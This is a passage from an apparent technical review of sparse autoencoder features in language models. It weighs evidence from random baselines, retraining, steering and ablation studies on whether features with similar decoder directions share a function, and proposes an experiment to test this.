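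They scored the dictionaries on standard tests. One test picks the single feature that best detects a concept, such as a programming language or the sentiment of a review, and guessing scores 0.5. Another tries to edit one fact without disturbing others, for example by changing which country Paris is in but not which language its people speak. The results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active on average, were:

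| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When a language model used a feature's written description to predict whether the feature was active, it was 88% accurate for the version with a near-random decoder and 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary.

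Korznikov and colleagues conclude that scores like these don't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They overstate slightly when they say the random versions match trained ones, since the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small enough to undermine the common argument that the features on a map must be real because their labels make sense.

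None of these tests measures whether neighbouring features are related, but the version with a fixed random decoder would be a good baseline for a test that does. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, and chance alone determines which feature that is. Many features could still have sensible labels, so a blind test could mix neighbourhoods from the random decoder with real ones and compare how often readers find a theme in each kind.

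The version that stays near its random start would be a poor baseline, because features can form close neighbourhoods without moving far. Suppose many features start in perpendicular directions, and each tilts towards the same new direction until its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8. Each then has a cosine of 0.6 with the new direction, and any two of them have a cosine of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The least similar pair on the Llama Scope map of disasters had a cosine of 0.28. Learning could therefore produce a neighbourhood that close even if every feature in it stayed near its start.

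Korznikov and colleagues also drew some random directions from a distribution with the same overall spread as the model's activation vectors. These directions would be a stricter baseline for cosine similarities because they account for the overlap caused by unevenly spread activations.

Some of the evidence that related features have similar directions doesn't depend on readable labels, so these results don't undermine it. One example is Li and colleagues' comparison of co-activation groups with decoder directions.

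### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained ordinary dictionaries on the activations and had a language model describe the features.

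In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was larger in small models, which agrees with the shuffled-weight control that Bricken and colleagues ran on their one-layer model. But in trained models, the features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they continued to respond to just one or a few.

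Clusters of features for particular words are weak evidence about what a model computes. In one variant, Heap and colleagues kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input) and randomised the other weights. Words with similar embeddings might keep fairly similar activation vectors through the random layers, so their features could be neighbours. The cluster of compass directions in GPT-2 Small shows that the input alone can be enough to produce a cluster. Comparing neighbourhoods in this variant with those in the trained model would show how much the later layers add.

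Random models less obviously explain neighbourhoods that combine many different words and phrases, such as the inner-conflict neighbourhood in Claude 3 Sonnet. But responding to many different tokens is only a rough sign that a feature is abstract. And Heap and colleagues' results concern individual features, so they don't show how many abstract neighbourhoods would appear by chance.

### Training again with a different random seed

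If a neighbourhood reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, which requires its features to reappear too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. They matched features one to one between the two dictionaries, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

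Dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each were in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and those with more active features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Many of the features without a counterpart had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't mean that a feature will reappear in another dictionary.

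Given these figures, much of a neighbourhood will probably change between dictionaries. If whether one feature has a counterpart were independent of whether its neighbours do, only about four of a Pythia feature's ten nearest neighbours would have a counterpart in the second dictionary. When two neighbours both have counterparts, those counterparts may be further apart than the original features. Suppose each new feature has a cosine of 0.7 with its old counterpart and the differences are unrelated. A cosine of 0.6 between two old features would then fall to about $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.29$ between the new ones. With matches of 0.95, it would fall only to about 0.54.

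Other dictionaries are more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. They required a cosine of 0.7 between decoder vectors only, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none.

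Removing unstable features did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. These results are a reason to be especially cautious about clusters of word fragments on a map.

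Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. That part has an effective size of 59–65% of the space's dimensions, so any random direction would have roughly that share of its squared length inside it. The result suggests that retraining builds different features from the same part of the space, but it is far too coarse to show that particular neighbours stay together.

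A counterpart with a similar direction may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of output effects. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed the output test rose between layers 6 and 11.

### Larger dictionaries and disappearing neighbours

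Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* takes this as a sign that no single dictionary contains the model's basic units. But in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that such units exist, and that a larger dictionary finds more of them as long as it can use enough features at once.

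The tests used two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Between 26% and 59% had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained on different texts.

Many features persisted, but the similarities between related features did not always last. Peng and colleagues looked at features for words beginning with "a", such as those for the prefixes "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between these features was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 0.008 in one of about 131,000. A typical cosine between random directions in the model's 3,072 dimensions is 0.018, so in the larger dictionary these related features were no closer than unrelated ones.

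They explain this as a form of absorption, in which a dictionary with too few features, or too few active at once, mixes a general direction into each specific feature. They used the directions from the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the basic units, and found that the "ab" feature in a dictionary of 2,048 was roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", while the "ap" feature was 0.84 parts "ap" and 0.34 parts "a". The shared part alone contributes $0.36 \times 0.34 \approx 0.12$ to their cosine. In the largest dictionary, "a" has its own feature, so the other two no longer include it. The "ab" feature is then no longer close to "ap", but it would still count as persistent because its cosine with its replacement is about 0.85, which is above 0.7.

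Peng and colleagues believe that the place features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are neighbours for the same reason. If so, they all include a direction for the region, and would move apart in a dictionary that used enough features at once. This prediction is testable, but one family of spelling features in an embedding model is weak evidence for it. The largest dictionary also allowed 128 active features instead of 64, so its size may not be the main reason for the drop. In a related test, the general "a" feature disappeared at medium dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones, but this no longer happened when the smaller dictionaries were also allowed 128 active features.

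There is a more basic reason not to read too much into these cosines. Suppose that an animal feature with direction $a_0$ is active whenever a dog feature with direction $a_1$ is. For any $\lambda \geq 0$, the same activation vector has another description:

$$z_0 a_0 + z_1 a_1 = (z_0 + \lambda z_1)\, a_0 + z_1 (a_1 - \lambda a_0)$$

Both features are active on the same inputs as before, but the dog feature has a different direction. Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the directions of such features are not unique. Changing the directions also affects neighbourhoods. If the directions for animals, dogs and cats start out perpendicular and $\lambda = 1$ for both dogs and cats, the cosine between dogs and cats rises from 0 to 0.5, and the cosine of each with animals falls from 0 to −0.71.

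A penalty on the sum of activations would favour the original version. Designs that keep only the $k$ largest activations do not, so they allow dictionaries with quite different neighbourhoods to reconstruct the data equally well.

### Different features for the same shape

In response to the evidence of instability, Bhalla and colleagues argue that two dictionaries can cover the same manifold equally well with different features. They compared dictionaries of several designs by optimal transport, as Suvorikova and colleagues did with retrained dictionaries. The decoder directions matched poorly, activations on random text matched slightly better, and activations on inputs from a single manifold matched well. The dictionaries were therefore much more similar in how they represented positions along a manifold than in their individual features. Because the comparison was between different designs,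 it doesn't show how much of the change between random seeds comes from covering the same manifold with different features.

A circle would explain few of the missing matches. If one dictionary covers a circle with eight evenly spaced features and another uses eight that lie halfway between them, every feature still has a match with a cosine of 0.92. With four features each, the best matches have a cosine of 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7.

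The explanation works better when a few features share a space with more dimensions. Six features can cover three dimensions by pointing both ways along each axis. If a second dictionary rotates the axes, one of its features may have a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in the first. With twenty features in ten dimensions, this can fall to 0.32. Both dictionaries could rebuild the same data exactly, but some of their features would not count as matches. This fits the finding that unstable GPT-2 features cover the same large part of the activation space each time the dictionary is retrained.

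Peng and colleagues point out that manifolds don't rule out stable basic units either. A fixed set of features with unrelated directions can trace a curve if their activations rise and fall in a coordinated way. Small sets of features from their dictionaries reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. In that case the features would reappear after retraining, but they need not be neighbours on a map.

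Researchers could test which account fits a particular neighbourhood by finding the group of features that covers a concept in each of several retrained dictionaries. They could then compare the features' directions and the shapes that the groups reconstruct. If the shapes agree but the directions do not, the group is a better unit to interpret than any of its members, and the distances between its points on a single map depend partly on the random seed.

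## Interventions on features with similar directions

The direct way to test whether two features share a function is to remove or strengthen each one and compare the effects on the output. No published study seems to have done this for near neighbours across a whole dictionary. Existing experiments intervene on related pairs, such as features from successive layers or from retrained dictionaries, or on groups of neighbours at once.

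### From one layer to the next

Each layer of a transformer adds to the activation vector, and part of what it adds comes from a small feed-forward network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) asked whether decoder cosine can predict which features influence which in Pythia-160M. They trained one dictionary on activation vectors after layer 7, one on what the MLP in layer 8 adds, and one on activation vectors after layer 8. All the decoder vectors lie in the same space, so cosines between vectors from different dictionaries are meaningful.

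They looked for triples in which an earlier feature $s$ and an update feature $u$ from the MLP together lead to a later feature $t$. For example, an earlier feature for the word "Golden" and an update feature for landmarks might lead to a later feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. To find candidates, they measured how much more active $t$ is when $s$ and $u$ occur together than their separate associations with $t$ would predict. After pruning, 262,735 triples remained.

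They then tested each triple by ablation. At tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, they subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP's output and recalculated the activation of $t$. The ablation score is

$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde f_t \mid s, u]}{\mathrm{std}(f_t)}$$

where $f_t$ is the later feature's activation before the removal and $\tilde f_t$ is its activation afterwards. They called an effect strong if $A$ was at least 2 or at most −2.

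| Triples | Number | Share with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 14.5% |
| Update–later cosine of at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 66.2% |
| Update–later cosine of at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 70.2% |

A high cosine is therefore a good sign that removing the update feature will affect the later one. But in 88.0% of the triples with strong effects, neither the earlier feature nor the update feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 still missed 62.1% of these triples.

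The result was weaker for a second model, Gemma-3-4B. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong effects, and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples for this model, so these figures don't describe all its links. A list of the 30,000 triples with the highest update–later cosines would have contained 68.2% of the strong effects they found.

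Droste and colleagues think that the low-cosine links depend on the earlier and update features acting together. The ablation itself is weak evidence for this, because no further layers run between the removal and the measurement. If the update feature has activation $a$, removing it changes the later feature's input by exactly $-a\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$, whatever the earlier feature is doing. Here $e_t$ is the later feature's encoder vector, which can differ a lot from its decoder vector. Some of the links that decoder cosine missed might therefore be visible in the cosine between $d_u$ and $e_t$. (The later dictionary allows only 100 active features, so competition between them also matters.)

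A separate test supports their interpretation better. When they removed the earlier feature instead, the update feature's activation fell sharply in 91.9% of 4,096 high-ranking pairs.

A "strong" effect can also be a small change in the feature's activation, because the standard deviation in the score appears to cover all tokens, including those where the feature is off. A feature that has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000 and is off on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a fall from 10 to 9.3 would count as a strong effect.

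The two features in each pair also come from different dictionaries, so they would not be neighbours on a map of either one. A high cosine between an update feature and a later feature means that the first adds roughly the direction that the second represents. Two neighbours in one dictionary both describe the same activation vector, and neither needs to influence the other. The 70.2% therefore does not estimate how often neighbours share a function.

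### Similar features in adjacent layers

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of similar features more directly. They studied what Gemma-2-9B does when a supplied text contradicts what it learned in training. Steering with one feature from layer 28 was especially effective at making the model answer from the text. They then identified the features in other layers whose decoder vectors were most similar to that feature's, and steered with each separately.

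Some features in adjacent layers had high cosine similarity with the original feature and strong steering effects. Both tended to decline in more distant layers.

Because the two declined together, the weaker effects could be due to either the different directions or the different layers. But when Zhang and colleagues added the layer-28 decoder vector itself in earlier layers, it worked about as well as in its own layer. This suggests the direction mattered more.

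The evidence covers a single feature, chosen because it had a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues measured that effect by how many answers changed, but two features could change the same number of answers in different ways. Much of the activation vector carries over from one layer to the next, so similar features in adjacent layers may be versions of the same feature. Similar behaviour is therefore less surprising in these features than in two separate features from one dictionary.

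### Matched features in retrained dictionaries

Retrained dictionaries provide a more careful comparison of output effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* paired features from dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It removed each feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, over the same images:

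$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect ($\epsilon \le 0.25$). Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the partners came from a dictionary with random decoder vectors or were shuffled among the trained features.

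A high decoder cosine was not enough for a pair to pass. In one check, the study copied a dictionary and shuffled the encoder vectors among the copy's features, leaving the decoder vectors in place. Each feature in the copy then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its counterpart in the original, but no pair passed.

What the two features added at the layer where they were removed was a much better guide. The study calculated the same kind of error there, before any later layers ran:

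$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the second feature's overall activation strength divided by the first's. A rule predicting that a pair would pass if this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images. A rule based on decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for up to 3.4%.

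By this standard, most neighbours on a feature map would not be interchangeable. The smallest error for a given $c$ and $\rho$ is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair needs $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87:

| Decoder cosine | Smallest error at the layer, if activations are proportional |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |

Later layers could still make the final effects more alike, though they rarely changed the result for the matched pairs. The test is also stricter than most claims about a cluster require, since they need only its features to have related effects. A graded measure of similarity is more useful for such claims than a pass/fail threshold.

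### Features that detect one thing and produce another

The texts that activate a feature may reveal little about how it affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the input, from output features, which mainly affect the output. Two neighbours could have nearly the same label even though only one has much influence on what the model writes.

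*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with the feature's decoder vector made the model write the digits of years. This makes sense because a year often comes next in a date, but someone who saw only the label "months" would probably expect it to write more months.

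Chalnev and colleagues found that steering with the decoder vector of a London feature produced almost no text about London. The vector's best score was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both relevance and coherence. A vector they designed to make the London feature more active in the generated text scored 0.54. Even a feature's own decoder vector may therefore be a poor way to produce text about the feature's topic.

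To build such vectors, they first measured the effects of steering with each feature. For each one, they generated text with and without steering, ran both sets back through the model and its dictionary, and listed how much the average activation of every dictionary feature differed. Two features have similar steering effects if their lists of differences are similar.

In an early experiment on Gemma 1 2B, they used this measure to look for features related to weddings. Starting from a wedding feature, they repeatedly looked up features with similar effects and kept the ones that seemed to fit the theme. They then did the same with decoder cosine:

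| How they found the features | Features |
|---|---|
| Both methods | Wedding, marriage, wife, husband, relationship |
| Steering effects only | Wedding invitation, bride and groom, ceremony, familial relationships, photography, venue, party, marriage act, romantic, in-laws, newly-wed |
| Decoder cosine only | Parents, siblings |

Grouping by effect found 16 features and grouping by decoder cosine found 7. However, this comparison covers only one topic, which Chalnev and colleagues chose themselves. They also decided by eye which features belonged, and they don't report how many they rejected.

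Their measure of effect is also biased towards broad topics. Two features that both lead the model to write about weddings will activate many of the same features afterwards, because text about weddings often mentions venues and photographers, even if their immediate effects on the next token differ. Still, the example shows that features can steer a model towards the same subject without appearing in each other's neighbourhoods.

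### One feature, many effects

The effect of a feature can also change from one context to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The researchers removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and calculated how the score of every possible next token changed. Each context gives one vector of changes, and these vectors form a cloud.

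To isolate the feature's effect, they ran the later layers twice from the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation vector, once with the feature and once without it. Starting one run from the original activation vector would have mixed the feature's effect with the dictionary's reconstruction error. Removing the feature always changes the reconstruction along the feature's decoder vector, so only the later layers can make the feature's effects point in different directions.

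If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$ and there are $n$ contexts, the average agreement between contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value of $C$ near 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the scores in much the same direction. A low value is ambiguous. If removing the feature pushes the scores one way along a line in four contexts and exactly the opposite way in four others, $C$ is −0.14, even though all eight effects lie on the same line. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the effects lay along one axis, formed several distinct directions or lay within a few dimensions.

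They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of features came from tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier random sequence, or applying an invented rule such as "every storpist is a stopin". These features were active on at least 90% of the examples for a task. The other group came from a test of factual knowledge about which countries cities are in. The table gives totals for the three dictionaries and counts a feature again if it was selected for more than one task:

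| Pattern of effects | Copying, rules and similar tasks | City facts |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| One axis or several distinct directions | 0 | 26 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No defined pattern | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total with enough data | 239 | 10,632 |

Few features in either group had consistent effects in a single direction. Among the features for copying, rule-following and similar tasks, 74 of the 80 with a defined pattern had diffuse effects. Many more features for city facts had effects that fitted into a few dimensions, but those effects usually involved several directions.

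A feature with diffuse effects can still be important. In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words among distractors and give the label assigned to them earlier in the prompt. Removing nine of the selected features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues suggest that such features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has the same role whatever the word is, but it should raise the score of "apple" when the word is "apple" and the score of "car" when the word is "car".

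The numbers also depend on how effects were measured and classified. The comparison used raw scores across the entire vocabulary, so implausible words may have had too much weight, as with the "pone" features. Effects on probabilities might look more consistent. The cut-offs for each pattern were also a matter of choice, and about two-thirds of the features in the first group had no defined pattern.

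If a feature's effect changes with the prompt, then whether its neighbour has the same effect depends on how the two are compared. Suppose two neighbouring features both help with copying. In a prompt where the answer is "apple", both raise the score of "apple", so their effects agree. Comparing the first feature's effect in that prompt with the second's in a prompt about a car would show almost no agreement. Averaging each feature's effects over many prompts before comparing them could also remove most of what they have in common.

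The effects of two features should be compared in the same context. Where this isn't possible, the consistency of each feature's own effects across contexts provides a baseline. If a feature's effects in different contexts have an average cosine of only 0.1 with each other, a cosine of 0.1 with a neighbour's effects in other contexts is not evidence that the two features differ.

### Neighbours within one dictionary

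Two studies of steering consider neighbours within a single dictionary, but neither compares their effects pair by pair. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood was.

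Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the amount of steering needed was −0.55 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at about −0.2, and was absent in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B.

Khan and colleagues explain this by saying that steering with a feature also recruits its neighbours, which help if they promote the same behaviour. But the later layers receive only the altered activation vector and don't use the dictionary to process it, so deleting the neighbours from the dictionary would not change the effect of steering. It seems more likely that crowded areas of the dictionary coincide with directions to which the model is sensitive. That could be true even if the neighbours had quite different effects.

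Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether groups of neighbouring features are useful for steering. They started with lists of features ranked by how differently each feature behaves on wanted and unwanted outputs. They combined the top features with their nearest neighbours on the same list, giving less weight to neighbours with lower cosine similarity.

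They compared adding neighbours with adding random features from the list, in a task where Gemma-2-2B had to avoid toxic text. Success rates were 2.0 to 6.1 percentage points higher with neighbours under all four ranking methods. Near neighbours were therefore more useful on average than other features related to the task.

Part of the advantage may come from a larger change to the activations. Two vectors of length one add up to a vector of length 1.73 if their cosine is 0.5, but only 1.41 if they are perpendicular. A mixture of similar features can therefore move the activation vector further than a mixture of unrelated ones, unless the researchers adjust for the difference in length.

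The individual neighbours also varied in how closely their labels were related. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a cosine of 0.44 with one for programming errors, and a feature for medical test results had the same cosine with one for punctuation. A feature for strong frustration or anger had a cosine of 0.20 with one for profanity and negative emotions. The two pairs with the higher cosine had less closely related labels than the third.

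### When neighbours compensate for each other

Removing one feature at a time can make two neighbours look unimportant even when the network needs at least one of them. Suppose two features each add 1 unit of the same signal, and the later layers need at least 1 unit to produce a particular word. Removing either feature leaves 1 unit, so the network still produces the word, but removing both stops it from doing so.

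*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) warns that in dictionaries with near-duplicate features, removing a feature that has a close neighbour may leave the concept partly represented. It recommends reporting each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature and taking it into account when comparing effects.

Its measurements suggest that compensation isn't the only factor. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, features with a closer neighbour tended to have larger measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Compensation alone would produce the opposite pattern. The relation was much weaker in two dictionaries that the researchers trained themselves, which had fewer close neighbours. The correlation also doesn't show whether a feature and its neighbour do the same thing.

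*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a language model can adopt, gives another reason why removing a feature may have little effect. The model may have the same information at several tokens, so it can recover what was removed at one position from another. The study therefore steers with features instead of removing them. It steers both forwards and backwards because the two directions can produce seemingly unrelated effects.

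### An experiment that would settle the question

Zhang and Wang's comparison of the features for "the" and for possessives comes closest to the missing experiment, but it covers only one pair of features and the score of one token. In GPT-2 Small, at least ten features together represent a position in a sentence, and most of them are active on different prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, looked for a similar test of these features and found no study that had established whether their roles differ.

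A larger experiment could start with 500 live features drawn at random from one dictionary, so that the sample doesn't favour those with clear labels. Researchers would pair each feature with its nearest neighbour and with two others at lower cosines. They would also need two kinds of control:

- **Frequency-matched pairs:** the feature and a randomly chosen one that is active about as often and as strongly as the neighbour.
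- **Co-active pairs:** the feature and one that is active on the same tokens as often as the neighbour is, but has an almost perpendicular decoder vector.

For each pair, they would collect varied contexts and remove the two features separately wherever both are active. They would also steer with each feature by the same distance, including in contexts where neither is naturally active. If $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ is the change in next-token probabilities when they intervene on feature $j$ in context $c$, the similarity of the two features' effects over $n$ contexts is

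$$S(j,k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c} \cos\left(\Delta_j^{(c)}, \Delta_k^{(c)}\right)$$

The average similarity between the effects of removing two random features probably wouldn't be zero, because removing almost any useful feature may make the correct next word less likely. The important result is therefore how much higher the average is for neighbours than for random pairs.

If neighbours had more similar effects than both kinds of control, decoder direction would give information about function beyond what co-activation shows. If their effects were more similar than those of the frequency-matched pairs but not the other controls, knowing which features are active together would be enough to predict this similarity. Results at different cosines would also show whether there is a useful threshold, or whether a neighbour at 0.3 is hardly more informative than a random feature.

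Removing both features together would show whether they compensate for each other. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each feature can partly replace the other. With five partners for each of the 500 features and 64 contexts per pair, the separate removals would take about 320,000 partial runs, which is a modest amount of computing for a small language model.

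### Checking a single neighbourhood

Someone interpreting one cluster on a map can make a smaller version of this comparison. Co-activation is a sensible place to start because measuring it requires no interventions. The comparison pairs need similar activation frequencies, since common features overlap more by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 20% of tokens will both be active on about 40,000 tokens in a million, while two that are each active on 0.1% will both be active on about one.

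Two features that are rarely active together may still share a function. They may have the same effect in different contexts, or cover different parts of the same manifold. Features that are never active together always have a causal similarity of zero, so comparing them requires steering with each one in the same prompts.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a steering test on a small artificial model in which the feature pointed the opposite way from the concept it matched. The output layer clipped the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Steering in both directions and at several strengths makes such mistakes easier to notice.

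The contexts should include ordinary text as well as the passages that activate the features most strongly, because the strongly activating passages probably resemble one another. Repeating the test on a second, separate set of contexts shows whether the result depends on the first selection. If pairs in the cluster have an average effect similarity of 0.45 and frequency-matched random pairs average 0.40, the cluster's closeness on the map is very little evidence of shared function. If the random pairs average 0.05, the features in the cluster probably have related functions in those contexts.
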